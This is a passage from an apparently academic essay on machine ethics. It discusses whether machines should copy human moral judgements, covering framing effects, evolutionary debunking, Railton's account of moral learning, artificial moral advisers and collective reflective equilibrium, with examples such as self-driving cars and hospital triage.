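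The remaining argument is that rules written in advance leave out circumstances that matter. People notice many of these circumstances without having listed them, so a machine trained on their evaluations could catch what a rule misses. For example, a car with a breathalyser won't start for a woman who has been drinking, even if she is trying to escape a violent partner. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use this case to show how hard it is to say what a good machine would do. Formosa and Ryan respond by asking why a car that can't take her situation into account at all would be better.

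A trained machine will take into account that a drunk driver is being chased only if its sensors and training let it recognise such a situation, and language models still miss moral details that nobody points out. Drunk drivers could also learn to claim falsely that someone was chasing them. Still, people's judgements about cases contain more than the rules they can state. Susan and Michael Anderson, who built the medical ethics program MedEthEx, say that it extracted from experts' judgements a principle that nobody had stated before. Doctors could then read and dispute the principle, which they couldn't do with the judgements of an opaque network.

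### Modelling people's morality and acting on it

All these arguments end with advice for designers, but psychological findings don't contain any advice. Philosophers associate this gap between "is" and "ought" with David Hume.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* uses the example of a demolition crew about to blow up an old factory to show that moral conclusions don't follow from facts alone. A thermal monitor shows that there is probably a person inside. The crew chief obviously shouldn't press the trigger, but that conclusion depends on both the monitor's reading and a bridging premise, that one shouldn't press a trigger if doing so will kill an innocent person. Everyone accepts that premise, so nobody bothers to state it. An argument that cheating on taxes is wrong because a certain brain area is active whenever people judge it wrong would also need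 a bridging premise, one linking activity in that area to wrongness, but nobody has a good reason to believe such a premise.

Studies find that most people would spare the younger pedestrian. Concluding that a car should do the same requires a further premise, that cars should do what most people judge best. Whether a designer needs a premise like this depends on what the machine is for.

A program that models human morality might warn hospital managers that nine in ten nurses would consider a new rota unfair. The warning is correct only if the data represent the nurses and the predictions are accurate, and both are matters of fact. The managers might use the warning to improve the rota or just to prepare for complaints.

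Now suppose the program rejects the rota by itself because the nurses would think it unfair. The nurses' moral views then have authority over the decision, and the designer needs a moral premise to justify this. One possible premise is that nurses are good judges of fairness at work, so their agreement is evidence about what is fair. Another is that the nurses are entitled to decide because they have to work the rota, whether or not they judge well. Residents who vote for a low speed limit on their own street can have this sort of authority even if the limit is a bad idea.

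Evidence that people judge badly would undermine the claim that nurses are good judges, but not the claim that they have the right to decide their own rota. That right is weaker when the rota affects other people. If a rota that suits the nurses leaves patients unattended at night, the nurses' agreement isn't enough to justify it.

Some philosophers think psychology has even less to offer. Ronald Dworkin argues that even if we learned that our beliefs about justice come from selfish psychological processes, nothing would follow about justice unless we added a premise about justice. Most philosophers accept that psychology can't produce moral conclusions on its own. A few go further and hold that moral deliberation means weighing reasons for oneself and that facts about one's psychology are irrelevant. Designers can hardly adopt this stronger view, because how people will react to a machine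 is part of what makes it good or bad for them.

This objection therefore does not apply to Haas's plan to build agents that evaluate as people do, as long as the agents serve as models of human evaluation. A company that let such an agent run a hospital ward would also have to defend one of the moral premises.

### Judgements that shift with wording

A good deal of evidence counts against the premise that people judge well. In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. People preferred the first by about three to one. Another group read the same choice described in terms of deaths, with 400 people certain to die under the first programme,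 and preferred the second by a similar margin.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Cushman reported in 2012 that the order in which people read moral dilemmas affected their answers, and that it affected professional philosophers about as much as everyone else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes studies in which people judged more harshly at a dirty desk or after a bitter drink. These studies are much weaker evidence, because disgust had so little effect in the pooled studies.

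Moral judgements that change with the wording of a question, even though the facts are the same, are unreliable, and a machine that copies them will be unreliable too. A designer who asked people only about lives saved would build a machine that avoids risk, while one who asked only about deaths would build a machine that takes risks.

Designers can correct for the effects of wording by giving each version of a question to half the respondents. If they do this with the disease problem, about 50% of the whole sample will choose the certain programme, which will show that people have no settled preference between the programmes. That is reasonable, since both save 200 lives on average. This method works when the designer suspects that a difference in wording might matter and knows that it shouldn't. Nobody can test every wording, and deciding which differences are irrelevant is itself a moral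 judgement, though often an easy one.

### Judgements with suspicious origins

A judgement can also be stable and still have an origin that casts doubt on it. Drawing on Greene's brain-imaging research, Peter Singer argued in 2005 that our ancestors lived in small groups where people could harm one another only at close range, and that they evolved strong emotional reactions against doing so. In his view, this explains why people refuse to push the man off the footbridge but will flip a switch. Because it does not matter morally whether a way of killing existed in the Stone Age, Singer concluded that the special reluctance to push gives us no reason to let five people die. Greene has similarly argued that many deontological judgements deserve less trust than they get.

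The philosopher Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the neuroscience contributes nothing to Greene's version of the argument. He argued that the premise linking the neuroscience to the moral conclusion is either an implausible claim about brains or an ordinary moral claim, such as that physical contact doesn't matter, which philosophers could make without experimental evidence.

The best answer to Berker is that reflection alone can't show what influences people's moral judgements. Everyone may agree that physical contact shouldn't matter, but it takes experiments to show that it affects their judgements. This gives psychology a role, though a smaller one than Singer wanted. People also object, less strongly, when a switch drops the man through a trapdoor. Discounting the effect of contact would reduce the objection to pushing only to that level, and something other than contact would have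 to explain what remains. Evolution presumably also shaped people's preference for more survivors over fewer, so anyone who distrusts judgements because they evolved has to explain why that one is exempt.

Cullity's *As You Were?* examines how far such explanations can undermine moral judgements. If we can explain why people make a judgement without assuming it is true, their making it is no longer evidence for it. This doesn't show that the judgement is false, and there may be other evidence for it.

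His model is how we judge people. Suppose Fred makes me uneasy and I suspect that he is insincere. If my hunches about people have usually turned out right, my unease is some evidence of insincerity, even if I can't say what caused it. When it matters, I should try to work out what seems insincere about Fred and find out whether others react the same way.

Moral hunches are harder to check than hunches about someone's sincerity, because we may eventually find out whether the person was sincere, but no later event reveals that an action was wrong. Cullity suggests looking for the features that would make it wrong. On reflection, we may find that an action that seemed shabby exploits someone or breaks a confidence. A sceptic will say that people invent such reasons afterwards to justify what they already felt. Cullity replies that this can't be true of all our judgements about reasons, because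 anyone who argues that it is must rely on their own judgement about what counts as a good reason.

This defeats the sceptic who distrusts every moral judgement, but it doesn't help much against someone who distrusts only one kind. People also sometimes cite reasons that the facts rule out, as Haidt found with his story of the brother and sister. Designers can still use Cullity's method by asking people for reasons as well as verdicts and checking whether the reasons apply to the case. If someone condemns a sale because the buyer was deceived, and the buyer really was deceived, the verdict deserves more weight than one for which nobody can find a reason that fits.

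### What moral learning tracks

A more optimistic answer to the debunkers is that people's moral intuitions result from learning about something real. In *Moral Learning*, Railton (2016) starts by observing that "learning" is a success term. A child can come to believe that whales are fish, but she can't learn it, because they aren't. To speak of moral learning, we therefore need some idea of what moral success is.

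Railton tries to provide one without choosing an ethical theory. He lists features that many theories expect of moral thinking. They expect it to be impartial, general and consistent, to not depend on anyone's special authority, to guide thought and action, and to be concerned with the harm or benefit to everyone affected. Utilitarians and their opponents both think that harm matters, though they disagree about how much else does.

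Railton then explains how people might come to think this way by comparing them to rats. A rat that explores a maze forms a map of it that doesn't depend on where the rat is standing. When it rests, its brain runs through routes in the maze, including shortcuts it has never taken. Railton argues that people build models of their social world, and use empathy and imagination to represent how actions affect others as well as themselves. They correct these models when events surprise them. If so, a person's sense that something is wrong may draw on a lot of information about who is likely to get hurt, even if she can't explain it. Just as a rat can leave its usual path, she could also come to reject what her community taught her.

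The evidence about rats in mazes is detailed, but applying it to human morality requires a large inference. Railton also appeals to research on infants. In a well-known 2007 experiment, babies who saw one puppet help another up a hill and a third push it down preferred the helper. A much larger replication across many laboratories, published in 2024, found no such preference, so this part of the case now looks weaker.

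A deeper difficulty is that what learners come to value depends on the feedback they receive. *A computational theory of learning moral weights* proposes that people learn whose welfare to consider from how their decisions turn out. A person's weight goes up when taking them into account leads to a better result than expected, and goes down when it leads to a worse one. The paper's simulations include both markets that reward cooperation with strangers and environments that don't.

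In an invented example, a trader gives strangers' welfare a weight of 0.5, and each time he deals honestly he changes it by a tenth of the difference between what he earns and what he expected. The weight rises to 0.6 in a town where honest dealing earns him one unit more than he expected, and falls to 0.4 in a town where it earns him one unit less. Both changes are accurate responses to what happened. But strangers don't deserve less consideration in the second town just because cheating them pays better there.

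Railton could say that the trader in the second town hasn't learned anything moral, because he is becoming less impartial, and Railton's criteria support that verdict. But then designers can't assume an intuition is sound just because somebody learned it. They have to ask what the learner was rewarded for noticing. By this test, intuitions about cruelty, which people acquire partly by seeing others suffer, look more trustworthy than intuitions about how much foreigners matter.

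### Keeping today's mistakes

If some of today's moral evaluations are wrong, a machine that copies them will repeat the errors wherever people use it. Liu, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Moral Advisors*, give the example of a program that advises police officers. If it learned from past policing, it would be unlikely to recommend treating Black citizens ethically.

Copying human moral evaluations could also slow moral change. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2017) proposed a computational framework for how people learn to trade off different people's interests, and asked how such learning would affect a society's morality over time. That question becomes more complicated once people also learn morality from machines.

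Suppose the share of people who accept some cruel practice falls steadily from 60% to 30% over ten years. A machine trained at the start would still report 60% at the end, but one retrained every year would never be more than about three percentage points behind. The machine's influence on the people it learns from is harder to fix than this delay. If they have got used to asking it what is acceptable, their answers will partly repeat its old ones, and the practice may decline more slowly than it would have without the machine.

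People may also lose the skills they need to correct a machine's moral decisions. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins cite the philosopher Shannon Vallor's worry about moral deskilling, in which people who hand over moral decisions get worse at making them. Formosa and Ryan respond that people would still practise on each other, and on novels and video games, and that nobody has to delegate everything. They think it would be perverse to go on making worse decisions just to stay in practice. Their argument is persuasive for an emergency on the road but less so for deciding how to care for an ageing parent, which people may only learn to do well by doing it.

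One could try to build a machine that improves on current moral opinion. If Railton is right, a machine that learned from how actions affect people, and not just from people's verdicts, might detect a mistake before the public did. Its users would then have to work out whether the machine had found a real mistake or made one. Moral opinion can also get worse, and a machine that was slow to follow it as hatred spread would benefit its users. *Three Risks That Caution Against a Premature Implementation of Artificial Moral Agents* invites people who promise greater equality and better human morality from such machines to explain how they would achieve this. So far, evaluative moral psychology offers no answer, because measurements of what people value don't show which changes would be improvements.

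### Advisers that follow their users

The philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu proposed an artificial adviser that would let people get moral advice without adopting anyone else's values. A user would enter her own moral principles, and the adviser would collect the relevant facts and tell her what those principles require, unaffected by fatigue, emotion or distraction. Moral experts would set a few limits, such as a ban on recommending killing or stealing.

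Liu and colleagues argue that this proposal misreads how human morality works by assuming that people have a stable set of values to enter. According to research on model-based and model-free learning, the balance between the two systems varies with the task, the time available and the person's experience. People therefore form their values partly as they decide, and are never free of these influences long enough to state their "true" values. Events can also change values quickly. Someone who set up her adviser the day before she watched the video of George Floyd's murder might have wanted different advice the day after.

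The user also has to decide whether to take the advice, and she does so with the same biases the adviser was supposed to remove. Liu and colleagues cite studies in which people were more willing to act on an AI's judgement if it fitted their existing political and moral views. If the adviser learned from which suggestions she accepted, it could end up reinforcing the opinions she already had.

This is a serious objection to asking for someone's values once and then treating them as fixed. But it doesn't show that people have no lasting values. The aversion to harmful actions that Miller and colleagues measured, for example, seems to last for years. An adviser could rely on values that lasting and ask again about the rest. It could also ask questions instead of giving instructions, like the "Socratic" assistants that Liu and colleagues think might be a better fit.

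They see the most promise in a narrower adviser for doctors, who already share four principles: respect the patient's autonomy, do good, avoid harm and be just. Even there, the precedent is discouraging, because IBM's Watson recommended cancer treatments that would maximise disease-free survival and couldn't take into account that a patient might care more about something else.

### Reflective equilibrium as a repair

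Giubilini and Savulescu hoped that their artificial moral adviser would help people reach reflective equilibrium, Rawls's name for a state in which a person's principles and her judgements about particular cases support each other. She tests a principle against cases, and if it conflicts with her judgement about one, she can check whether she has misapplied the principle, revise it, or keep it and change her mind about the case. She can also discount the judgement if, for instance, it depended on how the case was worded.

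A designer might start with the principle that a machine should save as many lives as possible, then consider a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy visitor for his organs. Nearly everyone condemns this, however the designer words the question, so she adds that the machine must not kill one person in order to use him to save others. This rule doesn't account for people's extra objection to pushing someone to his death. She could add a clause about physical contact or decide, as Singer does, that contact doesn't matter.

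Psychology contributes to this process by showing which judgements are unstable and what influences them, but the designer still decides which influences are legitimate. Her premises include moral judgements from the start, so she doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is". She does have to defend the claim that judgements which hold up under this kind of scrutiny are a better guide than unexamined ones.

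One person's reflective equilibrium is a poor basis for machines that millions of people use. Savulescu and two colleagues therefore proposed a collective version, with self-driving cars as their main example. They treat data on public attitudes as one input to deliberation, which aims for coherence between attitudes, behaviour and competing ethical principles. They give public attitudes more weight on questions where reasonable people disagree than on those where ethicists largely agree.

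With the Moral Machine data, the deliberators might discard the preference for sparing executives over homeless people, however many people share it, because hardly any ethical theory supports it. They might keep the preference for saving more lives, which several theories support. Theories disagree about whether to favour the young, so public opinion would count for more on that question. But the German ethics commission had already ruled out favouring anyone by age. The survey data can't settle whether the commission's view is decisive or just one side of a reasonable disagreement, so somebody has to decide.

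The usual objection to reflective equilibrium is that coherence doesn't guarantee truth. A thoroughly prejudiced society could make its principles and judgements fully consistent. Railton's criteria help somewhat, because deliberators who take impartiality seriously have to ask whether they would accept the same treatment if they belonged to the group facing prejudice. The criteria help more if members of that group take part. Neither precaution is certain to work, but the deliberators would at least have to write down why they kept or dropped each judgement, which doesn't happen when a model is trained directly on the raw judgements. A later generation could then see which reasons no longer held.

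A machine that designers repair in this way will sometimes contradict the people it learned from. Suppose most of the hospital's staff would treat a drunk driver after the people he hit, even if his injuries were worse. The deliberators notice that the same staff would never make a smoker with a heart attack wait behind a non-smoker, and that under medical ethics need comes first in both cases. They decide that the program should give the driver priority. The victims' families may be furious, and the hospital would have to explain to them why need matters more than fault, because it couldn't say that most of its staff would have done the same.
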